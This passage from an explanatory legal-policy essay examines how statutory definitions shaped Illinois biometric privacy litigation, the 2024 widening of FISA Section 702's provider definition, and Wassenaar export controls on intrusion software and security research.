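When Gunnar was sued again in federal court, it relied on the "treatment" half of the exclusion instead and won at first. The Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Illinois, revived the case on 10 July 2026. In FindLaw's text of *Clements v. Gunnar Optiks, LLC*, Judge Frank Easterbrook gives three reasons. First, nobody had yet proved that the glasses relieve eye strain. Second, even if they do, the scan showed shoppers how the glasses looked, which is not treatment. Third, the exclusion refers to health care "under" HIPAA, which implies that a company has to follow HIPAA's privacy rules to benefit from it.

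The third reason matters most for how far the exclusion reaches. If the exclusion is meant to spare companies from following two sets of privacy rules, it should not help a company that follows neither. Gunnar's reading would remove Illinois's protection for the face data of people buying glasses, and federal law might not protect that data either. The court left all three points open for evidence, so Gunnar could still win.

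Sellers of products with no medical function can't use this defence. In December 2025 the Seventh Circuit let hundreds of thousands of people who had used Amazon's try-on tool sue as a class (Maatman and Zmick, 2025, *Seventh Circuit Affirms Certification Of BIPA Class*).

### Whose data is it?

The Act's consent rule applies to a company that collects, captures, buys or otherwise obtains a biometric identifier, and its rule on destruction schedules applies to a company that possesses one. This wording raises the question of whether either rule applies when a face template is stored on a customer's own phone. In August 2026 the Seventh Circuit upheld the dismissal of a suit by Samsung phone and tablet users because they hadn't plausibly alleged that Samsung had their data, according to Law360's *7th Circ. Upholds Samsung Win In Biometric Privacy Suit*.

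Apple has fared worse over its Photos app, which represents each face as 128 numbers. On 30 September 2026, a judge held that face data in Apple's cloud counts as Apple's under the Act even though it is encrypted, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Apple loses bid to end Illinois suit over faceprints in iPhone Photos*. The judge also ruled that one of the three groups of plaintiffs could no longer sue as a class. Two phone makers can therefore sell almost the same feature and face very different liability, depending on where the face data is stored.

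### A violation at every scan

The Act's most expensive problem was the question of when a violation occurs, which had little to do with its definitions. White Castle, a hamburger chain, required employees to scan their fingerprints to use its computers and see their pay slips. A manager, Latrina Cothron, sued over the lack of proper consent. The company argued that any violation had happened only once, at the first scan, which was by then too long ago for her to sue.

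In *Cothron v. White Castle* (2023), the Illinois Supreme Court ruled by four votes to three that a company breaks the law every time it scans a finger without consent. The court read "collect" and "capture" as covering every scan, not only the first. White Castle estimated that damages could exceed $17 billion for a class of up to 9,500 current and former workers, or about $1.8 million per worker. The court acknowledged the risk of "annihilative liability" but left it to the legislature to fix (Sidley, *Seventh Circuit Limits Potential Damages Under BIPA, Holds 2024 Amendment Applies Retroactively*, 2026). The court also described damages as discretionary, so a trial judge could have awarded far less than the maximum.

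White Castle eventually settled for $9.4 million, or about $1,000 per worker. Biometric Update's *Limit to accrual of biometric data privacy violation penalties a step away* notes that the sum reflected the new method for counting violations that the legislature was about to adopt.

### What the 2024 amendment changed

Senate Bill 2979 took effect on 2 August 2024. If a company repeatedly collects the same identifier from the same person by the same method, it now commits one violation, and the person can recover at most once. A similar rule covers repeated disclosure. The bill changed the Act's definitions section only to let people give written consent by electronic signature. The definition of "biometric identifier" is word for word the one Judge Chang quoted in 2017.

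The amendment therefore helped some defendants much more than others. Suppose an employer has 100 workers who each scan a finger four times a day for 250 days. Its maximum exposure for negligence was $100 million at $1,000 a scan, and is now $100,000 at $1,000 a worker. A photo app that scans a million people once each still has a maximum exposure of $1 billion. Apple faces a claim of up to $32.5 billion over Photos, according to Young (2026), in *Apple faces $32.5bn Illinois lawsuit over iPhone face scans*. That is $5,000 for each of 6.5 million people, or roughly half the population of Illinois.

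Before the bill passed, business groups complained that it did nothing for companies already facing suits, NPR Illinois (2024) reported. On 1 April 2026, the Seventh Circuit ruled in *Clay v. Union Pacific* that the amendment applied to cases pending when it passed, although the legislature had not expressly said so. Reginald Clay said the railroad had scanned his fingerprints about 1,500 times, which could have been worth $7.5 million to him alone, according to Duane Morris' *Seventh Circuit Holds BIPA Amendment Applies Retroactively*. He can now recover at most $5,000 for those scans.

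Under Illinois law, an amendment applies to pending cases if it changes remedies, but not if it changes substantive duties. The Seventh Circuit relied on the legislature's decision to amend section 20, which sets damages, and leave section 15, which sets companies' duties, unchanged. Several trial judges had disagreed, and one reasoned that the amendment redefined what a violation is, as Mondaq's *Seventh Circuit Weighs In on Critical BIPA Retroactivity Question* explains. That view has some force because the new text specifies what counts as a single violation. Under either reading, the first scan is still illegal and the Act covers the same data. Illinois state courts can disagree with the Seventh Circuit about retroactivity, but lawyers expect the ruling to lower settlements anyway, according to Law360's *Biggest Illinois Decisions Of 2026* (2026).

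The Illinois General Assembly's *HB2838* would rewrite the definition of "biometric identifier" and exempt locks and time clocks that convert a fingerprint or face into a mathematical representation. Almost every modern scanner does that, and the 2008 definition of "biometric information" seems to have been written to stop companies from avoiding the Act this way. The House sent the bill back to its Rules Committee in March 2026. A matching Senate bill, *SB3122*, went to the Assignments Committee in February.

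### How Texas and Washington drew the line

Texas passed its biometric law in 2009 and Washington in 2017. Their definitions resemble Illinois's, but small differences in wording settle some of the questions that Illinois plaintiffs and companies spent years litigating.

| | Illinois | Texas | Washington (2017 law) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | "Scan" of face geometry | "Record" of face geometry | Any unique biological pattern used to identify a specific person |
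| Photographs | Excluded, but courts have covered templates made from them | No exclusion | Excluded, along with data generated from them |
| Restricted act | Collecting or otherwise obtaining | Capturing for a commercial purpose | Enrolling in a database for a commercial purpose |
| Who can sue | Anyone aggrieved | Attorney general | Attorney general |

Washington's 2017 biometric law excludes templates computed from uploaded photographs, no matter how useful they are for identifying people. Google argued unsuccessfully that the Illinois law contained the same exclusion. The Washington law also exempts security uses, and Illinois business groups want a similar exemption. Washington partly filled the gap in its law with the My Health My Data Act of 2023, which covers facial images from which a template could be extracted and lets consumers sue.

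In *Rivera*, Google argued that the Illinois legislature's choice of "scan" over "record" meant a scan of someone physically present. Google could not have made that argument in Texas, where the law uses "record." Private parties can't sue companies under the Texas law, but the state can seek up to $25,000 for each violation. In 2024, Meta agreed to pay Texas $1.4 billion over face recognition.

Texas amended its law in 2025, effective January 2026, as part of a wider AI statute. Like Illinois, it kept its definition of an identifier, but it changed the exceptions, whereas Illinois changed the remedy. Companies may now use biometric identifiers to develop or train AI systems without following the biometric law, unless someone uses or deploys the system to identify a specific individual. A company therefore probably doesn't need consent to train an image generator on people's faces, but it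 still needs consent to build a face recognition product with them. If a company later puts the training data to another commercial use, the rules on storage, destruction and penalties apply again. The amendment also clarified that having a photograph online doesn't count as consent unless the person in it made it public.

### What the Act achieved

Civil liberties groups credit the Act with changing how companies behave, sometimes well beyond Illinois. The ACLU sued Clearview AI, which had built a face search engine from billions of online pictures. In a 2022 settlement, the company agreed to stop selling database access to most private businesses nationwide. The ACLU presented the settlement as proof that a strong privacy law can work. Facebook shut down its face recognition system in 2021 and said it would delete more than a billion face templates. It cited public concern and unclear regulation,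 so its $650 million settlement was probably one reason among several.

Supporters of the 2024 amendment thought they could keep these benefits while reducing the damages. The bill's House sponsor, Ann Williams, said it would preserve the Act's privacy protections, according to Biometric Update's *Amendments to limit biometric data privacy damages advance in Illinois' House*. Democrats on the committee voted for the bill, and Republicans voted against it.

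Businesses describe the Act mainly as a source of income for lawyers. According to Biometric Update, the Illinois Chamber of Commerce estimated that suits under the Act had cost an average of $11.5 million each in legal fees, and that lawyers had taken nearly 40 per cent of the proceeds. That average seems too high for a typical case, since White Castle's whole settlement was smaller. But the Act has kept some harmless products out of Illinois. Sony, for instance, chose not to sell its robot dog Aibo there because the dog recognises its owners' faces.

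## Why did Congress widen the definition of a communications provider, and how far did it go?

In surveillance law, a definition can determine which companies the government may force to help it, whereas San Francisco's ban and the Illinois Act limit what people may do with a technology. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act let US intelligence agencies require American phone, internet and cloud companies to hand over the communications of foreigners abroad. A secret court approved the agencies' general procedures once a year, but the agencies did not need a separate order for each target. Officials estimate there were 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

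In April 2024 Congress widened the definition of the companies that have to help. It wanted to cover one kind of company, whose identity was classified, but its wording appears to cover most American businesses.

### The company that the old definition missed

The 2008 definition of an "electronic communication service provider" covered telephone carriers, services that let users send or receive messages, and services that store or process data for the public. It also had a catch-all for "any other communication service provider who has access to wire or electronic communications", and it included the officers, employees and agents of all these companies.

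In 2022 a company asked the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court to set aside a directive, which orders a provider to help. The company accepted that it was a provider for some of its services but not for another. The government blacked out the company's name and the service when it published the ruling. According to EFF, The New York Times reported that the company was a data centre.

Judge Rudolph Contreras agreed with the company in the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Opinion and Order* (2022). He applied the definition to each service separately, so a firm that is a provider when it runs email isn't automatically one in the rest of its business. The disputed service did not itself let users send or receive messages. Contreras compared it to a mobile phone, which other courts had held only lets its owner use someone else's communication service.

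Contreras read the remaining category, the catch-all, in light of the three before it and concluded that it covered only companies offering a similar communication service. A business that stored data only for selected customers, not the public, would probably qualify. If the company in the case was a data centre, the ruling meant that the definition covered a cloud company storing people's messages but not the firm that rented space, power and cooling to it.

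The government also argued that the company had "access" to communications in the ordinary sense of the word. Contreras accepted that someone can have access to a database without ever logging in, but found that the company lacked the access the clause required. If the government wanted a broader law, he wrote, "its recourse is with Congress". An appeals court upheld the ruling in 2023, according to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Release of 2022 FISC Opinion and Order* (2023).

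### What the new words cover

Congress responded with the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act. The act kept the definition's old catch-all category and added a broader one, as the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025) explains.

| | Old text | April 2024 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of company | Any other "communication service provider" | Any other "service provider" |
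| What it has access to | Communications, in transit or stored | Equipment that carries or stores communications, or "may be used" to do so |
| Places excluded | None | Public accommodation such as hotels, dwellings, community facilities, food service establishments |
| People connected to a provider | Officers, employees and agents | The same, plus custodians |

A data centre plainly fits the new clause because it provides a service and its staff have access to the servers. The new clause omits the word "communication", which Contreras had relied on. The company could also no longer argue that it had access only to the machines and not to the messages on them.

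An office landlord also seems to fit the definition, because it provides a service to its tenants and usually has a key to the cupboard that holds their network equipment. The exclusion for dwellings might help the owner of a block of flats, but not an office landlord.

A contractor who repairs servers provides a service and has access to the equipment. Because the clause includes equipment that "may be used" for communications, it arguably covers someone who looks after spare routers in a storeroom. The law firm ZwillGen, writing about an earlier bill with similar wording, thought "custodian" could include companies that clean a provider's premises. It also warned that the earlier bill could cover hotels, which the final text excludes.

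The new clause excludes cafés, as food service establishments. But the exclusion doesn't apply to the rest of the definition, which could still cover a café with customer Wi-Fi because it lets people send and receive messages. In 2018 a federal court held that a cruise line offering passengers Wi-Fi was a provider of an "electronic communication service" under another statute, whose definition Section 702 borrowed. Restore the Fourth, a campaign group, cites businesses with customer Wi-Fi as an example of what the 2024 amendment added, but the old text arguably covered them already. The exclusion also protects only the café itself, so a contractor who maintains its router may still have to help with surveillance.

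### The case for the wording

In a letter to Senate leaders, Attorney General Merrick Garland (2024) called the change a narrow, technical response to 15 years of changes in internet technology. Assistant Attorney General Carlos Uriarte wrote in an attached letter that the amendment did not change who could be targeted, and that using it to target a business, a home or a place of worship in the United States would still be illegal.

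Uriarte also promised that the Justice Department would use the new definition only for the type of service at issue in the court case. Very few companies offered that service. The department would give Congress a classified list of them and report every six months on how it used the definition. He explained that the drafters had kept the wording vague to avoid alerting foreign adversaries to how the agencies collect information.

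Garland wrote that the surveillance court had identified the need for a legislative fix. Contreras's opinion was more neutral. He wrote that the government could go to Congress if it wanted a broader law, but he did not say that the law should be broader.

The claim that the change merely updated an old definition is also doubtful. Tech Policy Press' *The FISA Reform and Reauthorization Act* argued that the earlier bill would in effect restore a broad duty to assist from a temporary 2007 law. Congress had rejected that duty when it wrote Section 702 in 2008. If so, the narrower definition was at least partly deliberate, though Congress may not have foreseen how much communication would later pass through data centres.

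### The case against it

Civil liberties groups objected mainly to how many businesses the government could compel. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, argued that almost any American business provides some service and has access to phones, computers or routers. Many of these businesses could not pick out one target's messages, so they might have to let National Security Agency staff connect directly to their equipment.

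That equipment would carry a great many messages between Americans. Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center said the agency would be "kind of on the honor system" not to keep them, according to The Hill's *DOJ courts Senate on warrantless spy bill ahead of looming deadline*. She somewhat understates the rules, because the surveillance court must approve the agencies' procedures for limiting what they collect and how they handle it. But Uriarte's assurance doesn't answer her objection, because it covers only whom the agencies may target, and other people's messages pass through the same equipment.

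His promise about the type of service answers it, as long as the government keeps the promise. But the promise wasn't in the statute, and a new administration took office nine months later. The public also has little way to check whether the government is keeping it, since directives are secret.

A business could challenge a directive in the surveillance court, as the company did in 2022, but that company had what Contreras called "fully capable attorneys". A small landlord might not have such lawyers, and defying a valid directive can cost $250,000 a day or more, according to a later Brennan Center briefing.

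A court might also find the new clause harder to narrow than the old one. Contreras could point to the word "communication" and the words around it, whereas the new clause covers any service provider and then lists exclusions. Because the list expressly excludes cafés, a court could infer that the clause would otherwise cover them, and that it does cover office landlords, who aren't on the list.

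### Narrowing a definition without revealing its target

The Senate passed the House's text unchanged because Section 702 was about to expire. One senator objected in the Congressional Record (2024) that surveillance could continue even if the law expired, because the government had already obtained a new one-year court certification. Senator Mark Warner, who chaired the Intelligence Committee, promised to correct the definition later.

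Warner (2024) wrote in the *Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act Explanatory Statement* that Congress intended the definition to cover only the type of provider in the court case. He entered the statement in the record on 2 May, twelve days after the law passed, and courts usually give little weight to explanations that come after a vote.

The committee then approved a binding correction by 17 votes to 0, according to The Record's *Senate Intel Committee approves changes narrowing scope of Section 702 surveillance law*. The text, which Restore the Fourth published, kept the wide definition but let the government serve a directive under the new clause only on "a provider of the type of service at issue in the covered opinions". These were the two court rulings in which the government had blacked out the type of service.

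Office landlords could not have been sure that this correction exempted them. Senator Ron Wyden, who had tried to strike the new definition from the bill, welcomed a narrower law but called secret law dangerous. Jake Laperruque of the Center for Democracy and Technology called the correction "a very mixed bag" because it would bind future administrations but its meaning was secret. Glenn Gerstell, a former general counsel of the National Security Agency, replied that disclosure would defeat the statute's purpose.

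The correction would still have protected businesses better than the Justice Department's promise. It would have required each directive to include a summary of the type of service covered, unless the company had already received one. The government would also have had to send the directive to the surveillance court within seven days and later describe the equipment and the kind of access it wanted. The court could then have canceled the directive without waiting for the company to complain. This would have removed most of the overreach in practice, though people outside the government would have had to trust the court to apply a limit they couldn't read.

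A better solution was to name the type of service. In a letter published by the Brennan Center, a coalition asked the government to declassify it. If the target was data centres, Congress could have covered companies that house servers for communication providers and left out most landlords and repair contractors. Naming data centres would have confirmed the newspaper report to foreign governments, a real drawback but probably a smaller one once the report was public.

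The secrecy also made the original wording harder to check, because most legislators could not compare the definition with the company it was written for or judge whether narrower wording would work. Critics could only point to businesses that the definition shouldn't cover, and a drafter can exclude those one at a time without getting much closer to the intended target. A legislature that amends a definition to reverse a single court ruling needs at least to know what the ruling was about.

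Congress left the correction out of that year's defence act and never enacted it. In July 2025, the Congressional Research Service still described the wide definition as current law.

### The 2026 lapse

Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026, after Congress briefly extended it beyond its April deadline. The expiry repealed all of Title VII of the surveillance act, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) explains. Title VII included the definition of a provider.

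The surveillance and the definition both continue in practice, because existing court orders and directives remain in force until they expire and Title VII still applies to them. The surveillance court reportedly approved a one-year certification in March 2026, so collection can continue until 17 March 2027. After that, the government will generally need a separate court order for each target unless Congress renews the law.

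The *Government Surveillance Reform Act of 2026*, which Wyden introduced in the Senate in March with one Democratic and two Republican colleagues, would repeal the 2024 expansion of the definition and extend Section 702 for four years. It would also have the surveillance court supervise demands for technical assistance. Another Senate bill, S. 3893, would narrow the definition, while a House bill, H.R. 8035, would extend Section 702 without changing the definition.

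Section 702 was still lapsed on 4 December 2026. Baratta (2026) reported in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* that some members of Congress hoped to renew it through the annual defence bill. By mid-November, negotiators had not decided whether to include it. Starks (2026) reported in *Don’t put Section 702 spying law renewal in defense bill* that 27 civil liberties groups opposed the plan. They mainly wanted Congress to require a warrant before agencies search the collected data for Americans' communications. The provider definition has received less attention, although the privacy group EPIC still listed changing it among the necessary reforms in *FISA Section 702 Almost Certain to Expire After House Votes Against Extension*.

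Warner and Representative Jim Himes are two of the Democrats leading the push to renew Section 702 before the new Congress meets in January (Sledge, 2026, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*). Himes helped work out the 2024 definition, and Warner promised to correct it. Himes expects that the Democratic majorities taking over in January would pass "a very different 702". A renewal without amendments would bring back the 2024 definition, including its coverage of office landlords and repair contractors.

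## Why did export controls on hacking tools catch security researchers?

When governments set out to restrict spyware exports in 2013, their definition also covered tools that people use to protect computers. This happened even though, unlike Congress with its new provider definition, they could say publicly which companies they were targeting. Campaigners and journalists had already identified the sellers.

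They wrote it for the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that agree on lists of weapons and dual-use items, which are goods, software and know-how with both civilian and military uses. Thirty-three states founded it in 1996, and 41 belonged by 2013, according to Privacy International's *A guide to the Wassenaar Arrangement* (2013). Members change the lists by consensus every December, and each country then enacts the changes in its own export law. To export a listed item, a seller has to apply for a licence, which the government can refuse.

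Hinck (2018), in *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools*, traces the 2013 additions back to the Arab Spring, when it emerged that repressive governments were using Western software to spy on dissidents. Human rights groups sued a French company for supplying Libya's government with equipment that activists said had enabled torture. Other campaigners focused on Gamma International, the British company behind the FinFisher spyware, and its Italian competitor Hacking Team. Silicon UK reported that both companies' code had turned up in countries with poor human rights records. Britain proposed a control on "intrusion software", and France proposed one on systems that monitor internet traffic.

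### A definition in two steps

A program counts as intrusion software if it meets two conditions. First, it must be designed or modified "to avoid detection by 'monitoring tools'", such as antivirus programs and firewalls, or to defeat "protective countermeasures". One countermeasure shuffles the locations of a program's parts in memory so that attackers can't predict them. Another, called sandboxing, limits what a program can reach on the rest of the device. Second, the program must either extract or change data, or modify "the standard execution path" of another program so that it runs instructions from outside.

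The definition excludes debuggers (which programmers use to find faults), reverse engineering tools, copy-protection software, and software that owners install to track their devices.

The lists do not control intrusion software itself. They control two things connected with it:

- Systems, equipment and software that someone has "specially designed" or adapted to create, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software.
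- Technology, meaning know-how such as technical data and assistance, for developing intrusion software.

In the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Major changes made to the WA-LISTS 2012-2016* (2017), a British official explained why the lists don't cover intrusion software directly. If they did, anyone who took an infected laptop abroad might be breaking export law. Privacy International's *Export controls and the implications for security research tools* points out that antivirus companies also need to swap samples of malicious software across borders.

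General exemptions cover software that anyone can obtain without much help from the seller, and know-how in the public domain.

### Four products under the 2013 text

| Product | What counts as intrusion software | What needed a licence |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial spyware suite | The program hidden on the target's phone | The operator's console, the servers and the infection tools |
| Penetration-testing tool | The attack code it sends to a client's network | The tool, unless it was generally available to the public |
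| Exploit shared with a software maker | The exploit | Unpublished know-how for developing it |
| Automatic updater | A patch that gets around memory protections to alter a running program | Arguably, the updater that delivers the patch |

The definition worked well for the spyware suites. In *Considerations on Wassenaar Arrangement Control List Additions for Surveillance Technologies*, Anderson compared it with the catalogues and manuals of FinFisher and Hacking Team. The definition left out the program that runs on the target's device but covered the consoles that police use to operate it, the servers it sends data to, and equipment that infects a target by tampering with downloads. A customer can do little with the program alone, so controlling the rest was enough.

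However, Anderson notes that the controls leave out the cheap spyware people buy to monitor spouses and children, because it is available to the public. This makes the controls too narrow if they are meant to protect people from spyware in general, but not if they are meant to restrict what governments can buy.

Penetration testers break into a client's network, with permission, to find its weaknesses. They use the same methods as criminals, so the definition covers the testers' tools too. The British official's slides list penetration-testing software as controlled unless it is open source. Under this exemption, an attacker could download a free tool such as Metasploit, while a company selling a similar product with support might need a licence for each foreign customer.

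An exploit is code that takes advantage of a flaw in a program. Suppose a researcher in Boston finds a flaw in a German company's software. The researcher can send the company an exploit without a licence, but an explanation of how to develop reliable exploits for that flaw looks like controlled technology. Publishing the explanation would make it exempt, but would also help attackers before the company had fixed the flaw. After talking to the drafters, Privacy International said that the controls would not cover vulnerability reporting, but the 2013 text contained no exemption for it.

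Most updaters replace files with the owner's permission and defeat no protection, so they fall outside the definition. "Hot-patching", which repairs a program while it runs, is harder to exclude. It is often used on servers that can't be switched off, and the patching software has to find the parts of the program that a memory protection has shuffled, then change what the program does.

### Why exploits resemble ordinary software

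The hot-patching example comes from *Why Wassenaar Arrangement's Definitions of Intrusion Software and Controlled Items Put Security...* (Bratus, Capelis and colleagues, 2014), which argues that the definition describes basic programming techniques and treats one possible use of them as the only one. Microsoft's Detours library, for example, redirects calls to a program's functions to new code. Programmers use it to fix, monitor and debug software, but malware authors also use it to attach malicious code. BlackICE, the first personal firewall for Windows, installed itself by altering the operating system's execution path.

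They argue that listing exceptions can't solve this, because the definition describes small operations while the exceptions name whole products. The part of a debugger that interrupts another program could count as intrusion software if someone distributed it without the user interface. Security also advances by automating manual techniques, and the export control lists restrict the tools that generate intrusion software.

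Some of their examples are weaker, such as the thousands of add-ons that change how the Firefox browser runs. The definition requires that software either evade monitoring or defeat a protection, and an ordinary add-on does neither because Firefox has a built-in way to load it. Anderson thinks that BlackICE and antivirus products also fall outside the definition, partly because the words "specially designed" exclude tools with only an incidental use for intrusion. This reading is reasonable, but it depended on export officials interpreting the text narrowly.

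Bratus and colleagues wanted to replace "intrusion software" with "exfiltration software", meaning software that sends out data it did not create and does so without informed permission from the data's creator or the device's user or administrator. This definition is closer to the harm, since a firewall doesn't need to send anyone's private messages to a stranger. But it would miss a program that plants false evidence on a dissident's computer and sends nothing back. The 2013 definition covers such a program. The new definition might also cover ordinary phone apps. They say it would not, because users approve the apps' permissions, but they define informed permission as requiring an interface that identifies every recipient of the data, and many apps probably don't have one.

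### What the supporters wanted

The campaigners who had asked for controls saw some of these problems immediately. In December 2013, Privacy International's *International Agreement Reached Controlling Export Of Mass And Intrusive Surveillance Technology* "cautiously" welcomed both additions but warned that the intrusion definition was too broad and the French definition too narrow.

The French definition covers only systems that meet a long list of conditions. On a network as large as a national internet backbone, the system must analyse traffic at the level of individual applications, extract content and data about it, and index the results. It must also be designed both to search by personal details such as names and to map people's relationships. According to Anderson, this leaves out much of the equipment that companies have controversially sold to repressive governments, because that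 equipment inspects traffic without mapping relationships. Broader wording would have covered equipment that ordinary networks use to block attacks and store popular content.

Privacy International promised to campaign "vigorously" against any control on security research products, and reported that the drafters had never meant to cover legitimate research tools. In recommendations published by New America, other human rights groups urged the United States to adopt the new controls. They argued that companies were marketing tools directly to governments, which used them to build surveillance into their countries' networks.

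### The American proposal of 2015

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security published its plan in May 2015, in *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation*. The plan was considerably stricter than the Wassenaar text required. Exporters would need a licence for every country except Canada, and the usual exemption for mass-market software would not apply. The bureau would normally refuse licences for products with "zero-day" capabilities, which exploit flaws that the software's maker doesn't yet know about.

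The proposal covered penetration-testing products and "proprietary research on the vulnerabilities and exploitation of computers". Under American export law, sharing controlled technology with a foreign national counts as an export even inside the United States. Bratus (2015), who led security research at Dartmouth College, told the bureau that many graduate students in the field were foreign nationals. Much of the research relied on confidential information from manufacturers, so the exemption for published work would not help.

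The bureau tried to reassure researchers in a list of questions and answers. It said that information about a vulnerability and its causes would not be controlled, but that data for making an exploit that "reliably and predictably" defeats protections would be. Bratus replied that software makers most need to hear about reliable exploits, because their protections already stop the unreliable ones.

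The bureau also said it knew of no defensive products, other than penetration-testing tools, that the rule would cover. Bratus listed several. Analysts study captured malware in sealed test environments that are specially designed to communicate with intrusion software. Cisco had released a tool that recovered victims' files by breaking through a ransomware program's defences, and that tool met the definition. Security courses have students attack deliberately flawed programs.

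The problem with sealed environments came from the Wassenaar wording, so every member that adopted that wording had the same problem. The bureau itself added the near-worldwide licence requirement and the presumption against zero-day products.

The bureau received almost 300 comments and later summarised their main complaints in the Federal Register (2021). Commenters said that the definitions covered more than the drafters intended, that licensing would burden legitimate security work, and that the technology control could cripple research. Some of the controls' original supporters joined the opposition. Privacy International's *US Publishes Proposed Rules Implementing 2013 Wassenaar Agreements* (2015) found that the proposal lacked "strong and clear protections" for research.

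To its credit, the bureau published the rule as a proposal because it didn't know what the effects would be, and it asked companies directly whether the rule would harm vulnerability research. Researchers in the United States exposed the proposal's flaws before anyone had to comply, and it never took effect. San Francisco's staff, by contrast, discovered their iPhone problem after the ban was law.

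### How the members narrowed the controls

In March 2016 Commerce Secretary Penny Pritzker announced that the United States would ask the other members to delete the intrusion software controls entirely, according to Learn Export Compliance's *Cyber surveillance export control reform in the United States*. They refused that December but amended the opening words of the controls on equipment and software, as the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Summary of Changes* (2017) records, though Hinck and the Federal Register date this change to 2017. The controls now apply to the "generation, command and control, or delivery" of intrusion software, and no longer to every tool that operates it or communicates with it. That should exempt an environment that only observes malware, but a penetration-testing tool remains covered because it issues commands to its exploits.

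A year later the members agreed to exempt technology exchanged for "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response". The Boston researcher can therefore explain the exploit to the German company without a licence. Both exemptions cover exchanges with people or organisations responsible for fixing the problem or coordinating the fix. They don't seem to cover a private training course, or two researchers comparing methods when neither is responsible for a fix. The exemptions cover only know-how, so a tool that generates exploits may still need a licence.

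The 2017 changes also exempted updaters that run only with the authorisation of the system's owner or administrator. But the exemption does not apply if the updated program is itself intrusion software. If a security product meets the broad definition, as Bratus and colleagues fear, the exemption does not cover its updater.

Katie Moussouris, a security researcher who advised the American negotiators, said the changes solved "a huge chunk of the problems", according to CyberScoop's *The Wassenaar Arrangement’s latest language is making security researchers very happy*. Defenders send each other attack technology across borders during worldwide attacks such as the WannaCry ransomware outbreak, and Moussouris argued that no licensing system could keep up. She said uncertainty about the 2013 wording had already led researchers to censor themselves, even in the United States, where the wording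 had never become law.

Moussouris also explained that arms control officials dislike exemptions based on a user's purpose because such exemptions are easy to abuse. A spyware company could describe a sale as incident response. The limits on who can receive the technology make that harder, and a note preserves governments' right to check compliance.

Like the legislators in San Francisco and Illinois, the members changed the provisions around the central definition but not the definition itself. Symantec, a security software company, told CyberScoop that the definition's "vast over-breadth" was still the basic problem.

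### The licence exception of 2021

The United States finally adopted the controls in a rule that was published in October 2021 and took effect, after a delay, in March 2022 (Mohawk Global's *Interim rule for new cybersecurity export controls delayed to March* (2022)). The rule used the narrower Wassenaar wording and added the Authorized Cybersecurity Exports exception, which lets companies send the controlled items to most countries without a licence.

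The exception does not apply if the exporter knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the item on a computer system without authorisation from its owner, operator or administrator. This condition separates penetration-testing tools from government spyware, which the definition treats alike. Penetration testers have their client's permission, but governments almost never have the owner's permission to use spyware on a phone, and a court warrant would not count as the owner's authorisation. A company selling such spyware therefore needs a licence even if the buyer is a friendly government.

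The remaining conditions depend on the buyer. A private bank in China can generally receive a penetration-testing tool without a licence. A Chinese software company can receive one without a licence only for disclosing vulnerabilities or responding to incidents, and a Chinese ministry needs a licence even for those purposes. Some legitimate defensive work therefore still needs a licence. The rule is based on the risk that a hostile government might keep the tool and use it for attacks.

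The bureau expected only 170 extra licence applications a year, at a total cost of $2,520. That figure covers about half an hour of form-filling per application, but not the time companies spend working out whether they need to apply. For the new intrusion categories, the bureau estimated that about 1,010 shipments would qualify for the exception and 50 would need a licence, but it did not explain how it reached those proportions. In *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2021), however, the law firm DLA Piper called the exception "highly fact-specific" and thought it would help with only a narrow set of exports.

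### Did the controls reach the spyware trade?

The European Union has controlled exports of intrusion software since 2015, yet Hinck notes that European companies continued to sell surveillance tools to Middle Eastern dictatorships. The definition covered the main parts of these tools, so poor wording does not explain the sales. A licence requirement lets a government block a sale, but the government may choose not to.

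Italy gave Hacking Team a broad export licence in 2015 and withdrew it the following year, after leaked emails had exposed the company's customers. In 2022 Greece acknowledged that it had licensed the spyware company Intellexa to sell its Predator software to Madagascar. Intellexa's founder, Tal Dilian, had moved the business to Greece from Cyprus, where police had seized his surveillance van in 2019. Both countries apply the EU's control list, so the same definition of controlled products applied to Intellexa after the move, although a different authority now issued its licences.

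Israel is not a Wassenaar member, but its law automatically adopts the Arrangement's lists. Here too, the government knew what was being exported. Its defence ministry licensed foreign sales of Pegasus, the phone spyware made by NSO Group, including to governments that used it against journalists.

The controls have had some effect in Germany. In 2023, Munich prosecutors charged four former managers of FinFisher, by then insolvent, with selling spyware to Turkey without the required licence. They could not have brought that charge without a licensing rule. But one prosecution is little evidence of how many sales the controls prevented, since a company that expects to be refused a licence may never apply.

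The United States has also acted against spyware companies by name. In November 2021 it put NSO Group and another Israeli company, Candiru, on a trade blacklist that requires a licence to export American goods and software to them. In March 2024 it imposed financial sanctions on Dilian and several Intellexa companies, which barred Americans from doing business with them. Because these measures restrict a spyware company's purchases and its dealings with Americans, rather than only the exports that the Wassenaar controls cover, they can put pressure on a company whose own government keeps approving its exports.

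Naming companies also avoids most of the trouble for researchers. A university only has to check whether it is dealing with a listed company, not whether its software defeats a "protective countermeasure". But officials can list a company only after they learn what it has been doing, often because its spyware has turned up on someone's phone. The owners can then set up a new company under another name, and officials have to find and list that one too.

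## What happened when export rules defined computers and encryption by a number?

Export rules for computers and encryption used numbers rather than phrases such as "protective countermeasure", which exporters of security tools had to argue over. A computer needed a licence if its rated speed exceeded a set limit, and encryption software generally needed one if its secret key exceeded a set number of bits. It was usually easy to tell whether a product exceeded the limit, but both limits ended up at the wrong level.

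### A speed limit for computers

In 1991 the US Commerce Department began rating computers in millions of theoretical operations per second, or MTOPS. The rating was a peak speed calculated from a machine's design, not measured on a real task. The department wanted to keep fast computers away from foreign weapons programmes, which could use them to design aircraft or simulate nuclear explosions.

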